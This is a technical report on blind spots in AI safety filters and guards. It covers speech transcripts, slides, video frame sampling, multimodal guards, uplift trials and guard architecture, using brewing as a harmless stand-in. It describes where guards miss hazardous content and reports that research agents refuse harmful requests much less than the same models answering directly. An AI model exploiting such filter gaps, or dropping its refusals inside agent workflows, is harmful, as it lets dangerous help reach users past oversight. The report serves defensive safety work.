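In Jin and colleagues' recordings, the Whisper service had a word error rate of 9.6% for the Indian speaker and 18.2% for the Australian one. With only one speaker per accent, the difference could come from the individual voices rather than the accents. CrisperWhisper, another recogniser, had error rates between 4% and 6% for both speakers, but the team had made the reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, which favours it. When they sped up the recordings by half, CrisperWhisper's error rate for the Australian speaker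 rose from 5.1% to 25.6%.

Larger tests also find differences between accents. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) covers 129 hours of English in 14 accents, and the gap between the best and worst accents was large even for models that did well on average. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) reports that gaps between standard and minority varieties of English persist from older to newer speech recognisers.

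The choice of recogniser can affect transcription accuracy more than the language does. The table gives word error rates from *BuzzASR* (2026), measured mostly on short sentences read aloud.

| Language | Whisper | Omnilingual ASR, 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malay | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Lithuanian | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Maltese | 26.4% | 4.7% |
| Luganda | 43.7% | 6.9% |
| Malayalam | 87.9% | 9.4% |

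A filter that used Whisper to transcribe a Malayalam lecture would be scoring a nearly nonsensical transcript. A reader model that recognized spoken Malayalam as well as the system Meta describes in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) would follow most of the lecture. Meta's system covers more than 1,600 languages, so the gap is narrowing for developers who adopt it or something similar.

Some languages remain hard for every speech recogniser. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) reports a word error rate of 47.5% for the top-ranked recogniser for Bambara, a major language of Mali, and 121% for Whisper's newest large version. *LoASR-Bench* (2026) tests 25 low-resource languages and finds substantially higher error rates for those with less than an hour of data.

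A developer who picks a speech recogniser from a public ranking could easily overlook these differences. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), for example, compares 86 models, but its multilingual test covers only German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

### Slides and silent demonstrations

Even a perfect transcript omits whatever the lecturer shows without saying. If a brewing lecturer puts up a slide of temperatures and times and says "hold it at each of these for the time in the second column", the transcript will contain neither the temperatures nor the times.

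Sinhamahapatra and Niehues' figures suggest that a transcript can leave out most of the specialised words on a talk's slides. They used a vision-language model to extract text from the slides in the first five talks, then removed common words. The speakers said only 81 of the 367 distinct specialised words it found. Some of the other 286 will be names or misreadings, but a conventional OCR program gave a similar result, with speakers saying 74 of 475 words.

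Slides also help a model recognise spoken words. After Sinhamahapatra and Niehues fine-tuned Phi-4-multimodal on speech alone, it missed or garbled 22.3% of the specialised words in one set of talks and 40.2% in the other. Adding the slide images reduced these figures to 14.1% and 30.6%. A reader model that receives both sound and slides may therefore recognise terms that the filter's sound-only transcript gets wrong.

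Demonstrations are harder to check. A brewer might skim the foam off a boiling pot and say only "and you stop when it looks like that". A vision-language model could describe the frames for the classifier, as it can describe figures, but stills don't show movement well and may lose the order of the steps. Reader models have the same difficulty, but there seems to be no published measurement of how well they follow an unspoken demonstration, so the size of this gap is unknown.

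### Sampling a long recording

An hour of video contains about 90,000 frames at 25 frames a second, so both filters and reader models look at a small sample. If the filter takes one frame at regular intervals, the chance that it catches a slide is:

chance = time on screen / interval between frames

Sampling video frames at a fixed interval always captures a slide that stays up for at least that interval. For a 60-minute brewing lecture, one frame every 30 seconds gives 120 frames. A slide shown for a minute appears in two of them, but a slide shown for 10 seconds has only a one-in-three chance of appearing.

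The gap also depends on which frames the reader model samples. If the reader model, like the filter, takes a frame every 30 seconds but starts at a different random moment, the probability that it catches the 10-second slide and the filter misses it is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 22%. If the reader model takes a frame every second, it always catches the slide, so the probability rises to 67%. Giving the reader model only the frames that the filter has scored removes the gap.

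Existing guards also work from small samples. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the guard in *GuardReasoner-Omni* on at most 128 frames per video, which is one frame every 28 seconds if spread evenly over an hour. They gave 16 frames from each video to rival guards that accept only still images. For an hour-long lecture, that would mean one frame every 225 seconds and a 4% chance of catching the 10-second slide.

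Low resolution is another limit. GuardReasoner-Omni's training reduced each video frame to at most about 50,000 pixels (roughly 300 by 170 for a widescreen slide), while still images could have up to 1.6 million. Even if the sample included the slide of mash temperatures, the guard might not be able to read it.

For lectures, a better method is to take a full-resolution frame each time the picture changes abruptly. A lecture with 40 slides then needs about 40 frames, a third as many as with one frame every 30 seconds, and the filter misses no slide. This works less well for demonstrations, where the picture changes constantly.

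Sampling the sound makes less sense. A filter that listened to one minute in every six would have a one-in-three chance of missing a three-minute explanation entirely, and transcribing everything is quick. *Stan* (2026), which describes an assistant for a thermodynamics course, reports transcribing 39 lectures, or 35.7 hours of sound, in 43.7 minutes, which is about 73 seconds per hour of sound.

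The same project found that giving the recogniser a list of the course's key terms substantially improved its recognition of them. A filter could supply terms from its hazard list, although the recogniser might then write down terms that nobody said. Sinhamahapatra and Niehues didn't see this problem when they supplied words from the slides. Among the specialised words in Phi-4-multimodal's transcripts, the share that were wrong fell from 25.4% to 20.0% on the first set of talks. But unlike words on the slides, most words on a hazard list are unlikely to come up in the talk, so a developer should check for extra false positives.

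### Audio and video guards

GuardReasoner-Omni and OmniGuard are guards that accept text, images, video and sound. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second. The table gives F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter version of each on most of their audio and video test sets. The two teams used different parts of MuTox and SafeSora, so those rows can't be used to rank the guards.

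| Test set | Content | GuardReasoner-Omni | OmniGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuTox | Speech, some of it toxic | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Nemotron audio set | Spoken chat prompts | 0.80 | Not tested |
| WildGuardMix-TTS | Chat prompts read out by software | Not tested | 0.88 |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | Spoken jailbreaks | 1.00 | Not tested |
| UCF-Crime | Surveillance footage of crimes and accidents | 0.90 | Not tested |
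| XD-Violence | Violent scenes | 0.96 | Not tested |
| Fake Video Corpus | Genuine and debunked online videos | 0.69 | Not tested |
| SafeSora | AI-generated clips | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| SafeWatch-Bench | Unsafe videos in six categories | Not tested | 0.91 |

The perfect score on spoken jailbreaks means little, because Qwen3-Omni, a general model, scored 0.998 on them too. Both guards did poorly on MuTox, whose speech is not made from chat prompts. GuardReasoner-Omni's high scores on crime and violence may be partly due to training on material from both collections. It scored 0.69 on the Fake Video Corpus, which it was not trained on.

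One comparison suggests that a guard performs somewhat worse on speech than on the same text. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 0.87 on the written test set Aegis 2.0 and 0.80 on the Nemotron audio set, which appears to be a spoken version of it, since both have 1,928 prompts. The loss is modest, but these prompts are much shorter and simpler than a lecture.

The published descriptions don't list recorded technical instruction among either guard's test sets. The spoken prompts probably include requests for dangerous instructions, but a guard can recognise a request without recognising a lecture that answers it. The *GuardReasoner-Omni* paper gives a step-by-step tutorial as an example of a video whose harm lies in the order of the actions, but none of the video sets is described as testing this kind of harm. A high score on footage of fights is weak evidence that a guard would recognise a hazardous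 lecture.

### Whether recordings are a minor route

Recordings arguably matter little, because most lectures cover material that also exists in writing and many have transcripts. A model can search and read text much faster than it can process an hour of video, so it will usually use the text.

This argument is strongest for tools that return only text, where the video frames never reach the reader model. The filter for these tools needs to score the transcript and handle recognition errors and spoken style.

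The argument that recordings matter little because written equivalents exist is weaker when a tool returns the recording, since the reader model needs only one version that gets past the filter. A written equivalent makes the recording unimportant only if the filter would let the written version through too. The slide figures also show that a transcript is often not a full equivalent.

It is unknown how often hazardous instruction exists only in a recording, or how much of it current reader models could use. It therefore seems reasonable to start with complete transcripts and slide text, which existing tools can extract, and to work on silent demonstrations later. The browsing tool should withhold a recording until the filter has scored both its transcript and its slide text.

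## When a missed document adds to the risk

The gaps described so far are weaknesses in a filter. The argument that such a gap also makes serious harm more likely rests on six premises:

1. Hazardous material exists in the form that the filter handles badly.
2. The agent's search finds it.
3. The filter misses it.
4. The reader model can use it.
5. Neither the model's refusal training nor a check on its answer stops the help from reaching the user.
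6. The user could not easily have got the same help without the model.

If any of these premises is false for a given document, missing that document adds little or nothing to the risk. The evidence on languages, formats and media is mostly about what filters miss and what reader models can use. Evidence for the other premises comes largely from studies of whole AI systems.

If an agent finds a page with one ordinary query, the user probably could too. A document that the filter misses is therefore most concerning when the agent can find or read it and the user can't.

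### Whether the material exists and the agent finds it

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes, without giving figures, that relevant technical knowledge also exists in non-English literature and communities, so tests in English alone may understate what a model can find. Nobody seems to have published a count of hazardous documents by language or format, and a detailed count would show people where to look. It seems safe to assume that some exist in the major scientific languages and in scans, because so much older technical literature is in those languages or has been scanned. It is less safe to assume that some exist only as recordings.

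There is better evidence that agents can find obscure documents. Two virologists from SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent for about ten hours before its release. OpenAI reports that the agent gave more accurate citations and web addresses than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. On tasks that didn't need several sources, SecureBio found it about as good as o3. So retrieval seems to help most when information is scattered or hard to locate, as is probably true of many scans and foreign-language papers.

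It is unknown how often an agent retrieves such documents for an ordinary English request. A developer could count them in its own traffic on harmless subjects.

### Whether the document gives the model anything new

The open-book test showed that even a small model can extract an answer from a page. But a missed document matters less if the reader model can already give the same information from its training. Blocking the page then changes little, and only refusals and output checks can keep the answer from the user. A model with filtered training data depends much more on the page for the answer.

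In OpenAI's tests, browsing improved scores somewhat on questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, but on virology troubleshooting questions the agent with browsing did no better than earlier models.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours with a version of the agent trained to comply with every request. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, but found errors that could set back a semi-experienced user by months and cost thousands of dollars. So a model can use hazardous documents well and still give unreliable help.

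### Refusals inside a research agent

Refusal training may be less effective when a model acts as an agent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, gave harmful requests to openly available models, first directly and then through a deep research agent, which plans a search, reads web pages and writes a report. QwQ-32B failed to refuse 7% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful prompts, when answering directly and 49% when working inside the agent. All seven models they compared on this set refused less often as agents, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

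These figures count a response as a refusal only if it contains a set refusal phrase. The study also had a language model judge whether each response was a refusal, and the two measures can disagree sharply. The table shows the share of requests that the model WebThinker-32B did not refuse.

| Test set | Phrase count, model alone | Phrase count, agent | Judge model, model alone | Judge model, agent |
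| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrongREJECT | 19% | 52% | 1% | 63% |
| JailbreakBench | 4% | 12% | 6% | 56% |
| SciSafeEval | 41% | 38% | 5% | 67% |

The phrase count showed no difference on SciSafeEval when the model worked as an agent, while the judge model's ratings showed a large rise. The judge model is probably more accurate, because a model can refuse in words that aren't on the list, and a long report that isn't a refusal can contain a listed phrase in a warning.

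To look for the cause, Chen and colleagues trained probes on one model's internal activations, one to detect refusal and one to detect harmful content. The probes indicated that the model treated the pages as neutral during the web exploration stage. During the report-writing stage, they indicated that the model recognised the material as harmful, yet it carried on. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats the work as routine because each stage is given a narrow professional task.

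Refusals may therefore be a weak second defence against a hazardous page that the filter missed. But these results come from openly available models with at most 72 billion parameters, and hosted products add further safeguards.

Some hosted models also refuse much more reliably than others. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models on 542 biology prompts written by experts. The most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous prompts, and the least cautious refused under 10% of them.

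The results also changed within three months. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose by almost 30% after Google added a safeguard outside the model, while refusals by GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell. A developer who relies on refusals to cover a gap in its filter therefore has to keep measuring them. BioTIER doesn't yet include prompts in other languages, and it tests direct questions, not requests that lead an agent to a hazardous page.

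### What a check on the answer can see

An output check examines the answer after the reader model has put what it read into the user's language. If an agent uses a scanned Finnish manual to answer an English question about an old Finnish ale, the check receives a few English paragraphs with temperatures and times. It can also read the user's question, which shows what the answer is for.

If the filter catches 40 of 100 hazardous scans and the reader model turns each of the other 60 into an English answer, an output check with a recall of 0.90 on English answers will miss 6. It will miss more if it tends to miss the same content as the filter, for example because the developer gave both the same mistaken rule about what counts as a recipe.

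The conversion helps only if the answer is in a language that the check handles well. If the pages and the answer are both in Japanese, both checks have the same weakness. If each check has a recall of 0.50 in Japanese and their errors are independent, 25 of 100 hazardous pages will produce an answer that reaches the user. The developer could translate each answer into English, score both versions and act on the higher score. This should be easier than translating every page, because answers are much shorter than the retrieved documents.

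An output check can also miss actions that an agent takes without describing them. After reading the brewing manual, an agent could order malt and hops, set a heating controller and reply only that it has finished. OpenAI's monitor scans the agent's tool calls as well as its answer, but a brewer's order for malt looks the same as a baker's. The monitor would be more likely to catch such actions if it checked each one together with the pages the agent had just read.

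Asking the user to confirm an action doesn't solve this problem, because a user who wants the hazardous result will agree. Confirmation requests protect users from an agent's mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 91% of the actions that required it, and before every financial transaction.

Some misses are deliberate. Anthropic aims its classifiers at extended help with CBRN weapons that goes beyond what people can do without language models, and doesn't try to block single, commonly available facts. That policy depends on a judgement about what users could do on their own.

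### What the user could do without the model

Uplift is the help that a model gives beyond what a person could manage with other resources. In a footnote to their warning about retrieval, O'Brien and colleagues argue that if an attack works by giving a model a search tool, the model probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool directly.

The reply is strongest when the user can understand what the search returns. Most people can read a scan as easily as typed text, and anyone can watch a lecture, so the model mainly saves them the work of searching and summarising. The reply is weaker for a page in a language the user doesn't know, or a table of unlabelled numbers, because the model also explains what the content means. Translation software can do some of this, but only after the user has found the right page.

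Three studies compare novices who used models with novices who had only ordinary internet resources:

- OpenAI hired contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology to take two one-hour quizzes on biological threats. Each person took one quiz with search engines but no language model, and the other with ChatGPT agent.
- Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model a virology workflow. Half of them could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.
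- Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

| Test | Without a model | With a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First OpenAI quiz, average score | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Second OpenAI quiz, average score | 37.8% | 36.9% |
| Laboratory trial, finished the three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
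| Laboratory trial, succeeded at cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Computer-based problems, adjusted accuracy | About 5% | Over 17% |

OpenAI designed its quizzes to detect only a large effect and found none. The margins of error are wide, and on the first quiz they range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. Participants also used the product with its safeguards on, so the scores can't show whether the agent had little to add or declined to help.

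OpenAI also treats the quizzes as evidence that users are unlikely to piece together dangerous information from individually harmless answers. But participants had only an hour per quiz, while OpenAI's threat model assumes that causing harm would take weeks or months of persistent questioning.

The laboratory trial had no such time limit, but only 4 of 77 people with models and 5 of 76 without completed the three core tasks. The difference is not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

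In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further through the steps of most tasks, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, partly because models could be more helpful with better tools and more practised users.

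Models helped much more with the computer-based problems. The odds of a correct answer were about four times as high with a model, and 89.6% of the participants who used models showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. These problems test knowledge and planning, which documents can supply, while laboratory work also takes manual skill. A missed document is therefore likely to matter more when someone is planning a procedure than when they are carrying it out.

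The one exception among the eight sets of problems is relevant to O'Brien and colleagues' footnote. On a long virology task, novices scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without. The organisers had given participants the key paper, so they did not have to find it. If that explains the result, a person who already has the right document gains little from a model. This also suggests that much of a model's value lies in finding the document, which is the step a retrieval filter controls. The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from one task and the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

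All three studies used models from mid-2025, and no laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release cycles.

Models have improved considerably since then. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices in the computer-based study scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. GPT-5.5 later scored 52.0% by itself. The laboratory trial shows that such a score may be a poor predictor of success in the lab, but it doesn't show that this will remain true.

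Even a large uplift might not raise the risk in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This judgement about a hypothetical result fits the idea that an attack has other obstacles besides a lack of laboratory skill.

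Uplift from foreign-language documents is plausible but hardly tested. The laboratory trial took place near Boston and required participants to know enough English to follow technical instructions. The Frontier Model Forum lists web-search baselines in other languages among the things that developers still need to build. Without them, nobody can say how much a model adds for someone who works in Thai. Ordinary search might give that person much less than it gives an English speaker, so the model would add more, but the model might also be worse in Thai.

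### Hosted and downloadable models

The developer of a hosted model controls the search tool, the filter, the output check and the user's account. OpenAI scans conversations for signs of biological misuse and bans the accounts responsible. In a trial, it ran two days of red-team traffic through its review system. The system queued every active tester for human review, and staff then banned them.

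Enforcement of this kind makes a single missed document less serious if the user needs many attempts. If each session has an independent 10% chance of drawing attention, the chance that at least one of 20 sessions does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But a coverage gap weakens this defence too, because a missed document produces no alert. An account that retrieves only such documents appears less suspicious than it should unless another check flags it.

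For a downloadable model, gaps in the developer's retrieval filter hardly matter, because anyone who runs the model can connect it to an unfiltered search tool. They can also try to remove its refusals. The main remaining defence is the model's lack of hazardous knowledge, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

They think that collecting enough high-quality hazardous text may be the main obstacle to fine-tuning. Retrieval needs only the few documents that answer the question. A company that sells search results to outside agents could still screen those results before delivery, and any gaps in its screening would affect every model that uses the service.

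If a hosted model refuses a request, the user can turn to a search engine and a free downloadable model instead. In SecureBio's test, even the best-scoring downloadable model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. SecureBio estimates that hosted models are only about four months ahead in capability, and concludes that their safeguards offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive alternatives are freely available.

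That conclusion is strongest for abilities that downloadable models already have. Many users also lack the equipment or skill to run a large model with its own search tool, so a hosted agent is still a real convenience for them. Closing a coverage gap in a hosted model's filter is most useful while that model can find or interpret documents that downloadable models can't.

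## One multimodal guard or many separate filters

Developers can check content in several languages, formats and media in at least three ways. A unified guard is a single model that accepts text, images and sometimes sound and video, and returns one verdict. A routed design has a separate classifier for each language or format, and a software router that identifies each piece of content and sends it to the matching classifier. A conversion design turns everything into English text and scores it with one English classifier.

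### One Finnish page in each design

Suppose an agent retrieves a scanned page with no text layer from an old Finnish brewing manual. A paragraph describes mashing, a flow diagram shows the order of the steps, and a small table lists temperatures and times under abbreviated headings.

The unified guard receives a picture of the whole page, so it can relate the table to the paragraph beside it. It may lose detail, because guards shrink large images. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels. If the guard reduced it to 1.6 million, the most that GuardReasoner-Omni's training allowed for a still image, the resolution would fall to about 130 dots per inch, and small figures in the table could blur. Any later error happens inside the model, so if the guard handles Finnish badly, the developer sees a low score but not the reason.

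In the routed design, the router has to divide the page into three regions and identify each one. It may take the whole page for a photograph and send it to the image classifier, in which case the Finnish classifier never runs. For any one kind of content:

recall = share routed correctly × recall after correct routing + share misrouted × recall after misrouting

If the router handles 95% of Finnish scans correctly, and recall is 0.90 on those and 0.20 on the rest, overall recall is about 0.87. Even when routing is correct, each classifier receives only a fragment of the document. A table, for example, reaches its classifier as a few numbers and abbreviations, without the paragraph that explains them.

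The conversion design runs OCR on the paragraph, has a vision-language model describe the diagram, puts the table into words and translates all of it into English. The classifier then receives the three parts together. Each step can lose information, and translation can hide the loss by turning a misread Finnish word into fluent but wrong English. It could also translate "humala" as drunkenness instead of hops, which would make the text harder to recognize as a recipe. If OCR preserves the decisive details on 95% of pages, translation preserves them on 95% of those, and the classifier catches 95% of what remains, recall is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

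All these rates are invented, and small changes to them would reverse the ranking of the two designs. The choice therefore depends on how well the available models perform each step.

### How unified guards learn

Developers of recent unified guards usually start with a general model that accepts several media and fine-tune it on safety examples. Larger models generate many of the labels or explanations in those examples.

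OmniGuard is a single guard for text, images, video and sound. Zhu and colleagues collected 210,000 examples of these media and of text paired with images, each labeled safe or unsafe and with the categories it violates. Larger models then wrote a short critique explaining each label. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model that accepts all four media, to produce the label, categories and critique. This version scored 0.772 on text, compared with 0.757 for a version trained on labels alone, and the critiques improved scores on images, video and sound by similar amounts. On two of three tests that combine media, the version trained on labels alone did worse than the original Qwen2.5-Omni.

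Zhu and colleagues, a different team, trained GuardReasoner-Omni in two stages. They first fine-tuned a model on 181,000 examples with step-by-step reasoning. They then ran it several times on each training example and kept those it got right only some of the time. On these they used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training favours the ones with higher rewards. The reward was based on correct verdicts, with a penalty for long reasoning only when every verdict was right. After this stage, the guard's average output fell from about 280 tokens to 177 and its scores rose slightly.

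SingGuard accepts text and images but not sound or video. The SingGuard team trained it on roughly 2.5 million text examples and 600,000 that include images. Many examples appear under several sets of rules, with the correct label recalculated for each set, so that the guard learns to apply the current rules instead of memorising fixed categories.

SingGuard writes "safe" or "unsafe" first and may then reason through the rules. The team was concerned that the reasoning would simply justify the opening word, so it excluded that word from the reinforcement-learning updates and rewarded the final answer. In hybrid mode, the guard stops after the opening word if it is confident enough. This makes it a cascade within one model, and as in other cascades, a confident mistake on an unfamiliar kind of page ends the check.

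Wang and colleagues trained SafeAtlas Guard on 1.5 million examples, all with images. For requests and answers, they used the verdicts of three existing guards: Qwen3Guard, which reads only text, GuardReasoner-VL, and Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter guard for text and images. They sorted the combinations of verdicts into five levels of risk, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe. SafeAtlas Guard gives a level and a score from 0 to 100, whereas Llama Guard 4 gives a safe or unsafe verdict.

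A guard that learns from other models can learn their mistakes. If all three of Wang and colleagues' judges passed a diagram because their own training included nothing like it, it would be labeled clearly safe in the guard's training data. Large models may also refuse to explain hazardous examples. GuardReasoner-Omni's developers had to use a substitute when their main teacher model rejected examples under its safety policy. This problem would probably be worse for CBRN material, so a developer building a unified hazard classifier would need more labels from human experts.

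### Accuracy on text

A guard of fixed size has to use the same parameters for every medium it covers, so adding images and sound could make it worse at text. The table compares the average F1 of unified guards with that of the best text-only guard in the same test.

| Unified guard | Text tested | Unified guard's F1 | Best text-only guard | Its F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OmniGuard-7B | Five chat-safety sets | 0.772 | ThinkGuard | 0.719 |
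| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | Prompts | 0.838 | Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.843 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | Answers | 0.753 | Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.788 |
| SingGuard-8B | Prompts | 0.874 | YuFeng-XGuard | 0.867 |
| SingGuard-8B | Answers | 0.877 | Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.860 |
| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | Prompts and answers | 0.837 | Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.825 |

The unified guards win four of the six comparisons, mostly by small margins, but their own developers ran all of these tests. OmniGuard's text-only rivals don't include Qwen3Guard, which is the strongest in several of the other tests. Wang and colleagues converted their guard's continuous scores into verdicts using a threshold chosen on validation data, which came from the same benchmark where possible. Most of the rival guards gave fixed verdicts that were not adjusted in this way.

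SingGuard-8B has the best average score on prompts, but it beats every text-only guard on only two of the nine test sets. Five text-only guards lead on the other seven. A developer with one narrow task might therefore find a text-only guard that does better, but would have to know which one to pick.

Related teams built three versions of the GuardReasoner guard: one for text only, one that adds images, and one that adds video and sound. In GuardReasoner-Omni's tests, the larger model of each version scored 0.808, 0.800 and 0.820 on text prompts, in that order, and 0.773, 0.758 and 0.750 on answers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the wider coverage doesn't compromise performance on text. That holds for prompts, but the scores on answers fell slightly at each step, and answers resemble retrieved documents more than prompts do. The three versions also differ in training data and underlying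 models, so the extra media may not have caused the decline.

Qwen3Guard has a middle category between safe and unsafe. With that category counted as safe, the 8-billion-parameter version scores 0.842 on prompts and 0.763 on answers. With it counted as unsafe, the same version scores 0.768 on prompts and 0.788 on answers. Moving this threshold changes the prompt score by 0.074, several times as much as any drop within the GuardReasoner family.

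Llama Guard 4 shows a larger loss on text, scoring 0.63 on text prompts in GuardReasoner-Omni's tests, compared with 0.68 for its text-only predecessor, Llama Guard 3. Its main weakness is content with images, on which it averaged 0.45 in Wang and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.74 on text. A developer who replaced a text guard with Llama Guard 4 would lose a little accuracy on text and might wrongly assume that images were now covered.

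### The case for a unified guard

Some content is hazardous only in combination. Zhu and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I want to fly" paired with a photograph of someone standing on a rooftop. Each is harmless alone, but together they suggest a risk of suicide. Separate text and image classifiers could score both parts correctly and still miss that risk. The table and the paragraph on the Finnish page are related in the same way.

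A guard that receives images and text together won't necessarily learn to connect them. To teach this, SingGuard's developers made training examples that split a harmful intention between an image and a text, so that neither showed it alone. A developer could do the same with captions and diagrams for a retrieval hazard filter, testing the method on brewing, a harmless topic, before experts supply hazardous examples.

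A unified guard can also apply what it learns in one medium to another. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training versions of OmniGuard with one medium left out, then evaluating each version on the missing medium. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Medium | Included in training | Left out of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 0.881 | 0.847 |
| Images | 0.783 | 0.768 |
| Video | 0.789 | 0.766 |
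| Sound | 0.646 | 0.651 |

The losses are small, which is encouraging for media with few labelled hazardous examples, but the underlying model had already learned to process all four media, and some of the sound tests are text prompts read aloud by software. The test shows that a guard can transfer a general idea of harmful content across media, but not that a guard trained on hazardous prose would recognise a hazardous process in a line drawing, which requires technical understanding of the picture.

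Published unified guards have also had little training on complex mixtures of media. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GuardReasoner-Omni's training data consists mainly of single media and pairs, such as text with video. A recorded lecture with slides, speech and a written handout would go beyond most of that data.

### The case for separate filters

Separate classifiers are easier to maintain. If Finnish recall is too low, a developer can retrain the Finnish classifier, rerun the Finnish tests and leave the others alone. Each classifier can also have its own threshold, and experts in one field can check its labels without understanding every format.

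Updating a unified guard can change its behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. When Zhu and colleagues removed text from OmniGuard's training, its score on spoken prompts also fell. Because knowledge transfers between media, a change to one can affect another, so every update needs a full set of tests.

A developer can still give a unified guard separate thresholds if it produces a continuous score, as SafeAtlas Guard does, but small differences in that score mean little. When Wang and colleagues asked which of two items was riskier, people's answers matched the guard's order 96.6% of the time if the scores were at least 50 points apart, and 34.4% if the gap was under 5 points. Ties counted as disagreement, so the lower figure partly reflects pairs that people thought equally risky.

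Specialised models also remain ahead in some media. SafeWatch, a video guard, was 79.8% accurate on a set of genuine and debunked online videos, compared with 57.4% for the larger GuardReasoner-Omni.

#### Covering related languages with fewer classifiers

A separate classifier for every language would be impractical, partly because most languages have too few labelled examples to train one. CREST, the guard that Bansal and Mishra trained on 13 languages to cover 100, offers a way to choose a smaller set. They selected the languages as follows:

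1. They translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages.
2. They ran every sentence through XLM-R, a multilingual model that converts text into a list of numbers, and averaged the lists for each language. This gave each language one point in a shared space.
3. They ran a clustering program that divided the points into eight groups, each gathered around a centre.
4. They picked one or two languages with plentiful data from each group, translated an English safety dataset into them and fine-tuned XLM-R on the result.

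The 13 languages are Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese.

The method relies on XLM-R giving similar representations to languages that share vocabulary, grammar or script. If its representations of Estonian and Finnish text are close, a boundary that separates harmful from harmless Finnish should be roughly right for Estonian too. The groups needn't match language families, because script may place unrelated languages in the same group or related ones in different groups.

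The reason for using eight groups is unclear. Bansal and Mishra report choosing the number that gave the highest inertia, which is the total squared distance of the points from their group's centre. Inertia normally falls as groups are added, so that rule would select a single group. The groups come from translated chat prompts about everyday harms, and languages might group differently on technical text, where they share many terms.

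CREST is one classifier for all 100 languages, so it could serve as the single text classifier in a routed design. A developer could also train one classifier for each of the eight language groups instead of 100 separate ones, although Bansal and Mishra didn't test this. Routing by group would tolerate more errors than routing by language, since mistaking Estonian for Finnish would do no harm if both went to the same classifier.

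### The case for converting to English

The strongest argument for converting documents to English text is that the best hazard classifier is likely to be an English text classifier. Few experts can label hazardous biology, and they mostly work on English prose. Conversion makes their labels useful for every format without any relabelling. It also leaves an English text that a human reviewer can read when a user disputes a block.

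#### Translating first

Joshi and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much translation could help. Their test prompts in other languages seem to be largely translations from English, so a guard's English score approximates its score on prompts translated perfectly back into English. Perfect translation would therefore raise the English-trained Nemotron guard's average from 0.64 to about 0.86, roughly level with the guards trained on many languages.

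On that estimate, translation helps little if a developer already has a good multilingual guard, but much more if the developer relies on a specialised hazard classifier that exists only in English. This is an inference from chat prompts, and it assumes flawless translation, which a scanned technical document in a low-resource language won't get.

If a language model refuses to translate a page, as Astroware's models sometimes did with harmful prompts, the filter should treat the refusal as a warning sign and hold the page for another check.

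#### Captions in place of images

In *GuardTrace-VL*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly tested the conversion of images. Their guard monitors models that reason about pictures. Each test item has a question with an image, the model's written reasoning and its final answer, and the guard judges them together. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 9,862 items of the same form.

For comparison, they replaced each image with a caption from Qwen3-VL-8B and gave the items to three text-only guards. The table shows results on one of the four test sets, which has 500 items and uses images designed to get round safeguards.

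| System | What it receives | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GuardTrace-VL | Image and text | 0.924 |
| ReasoningShield | Caption and text | 0.889 |
| GPT-5 | Image and text | 0.876 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Image and text | 0.811 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | Image and text | 0.760 |

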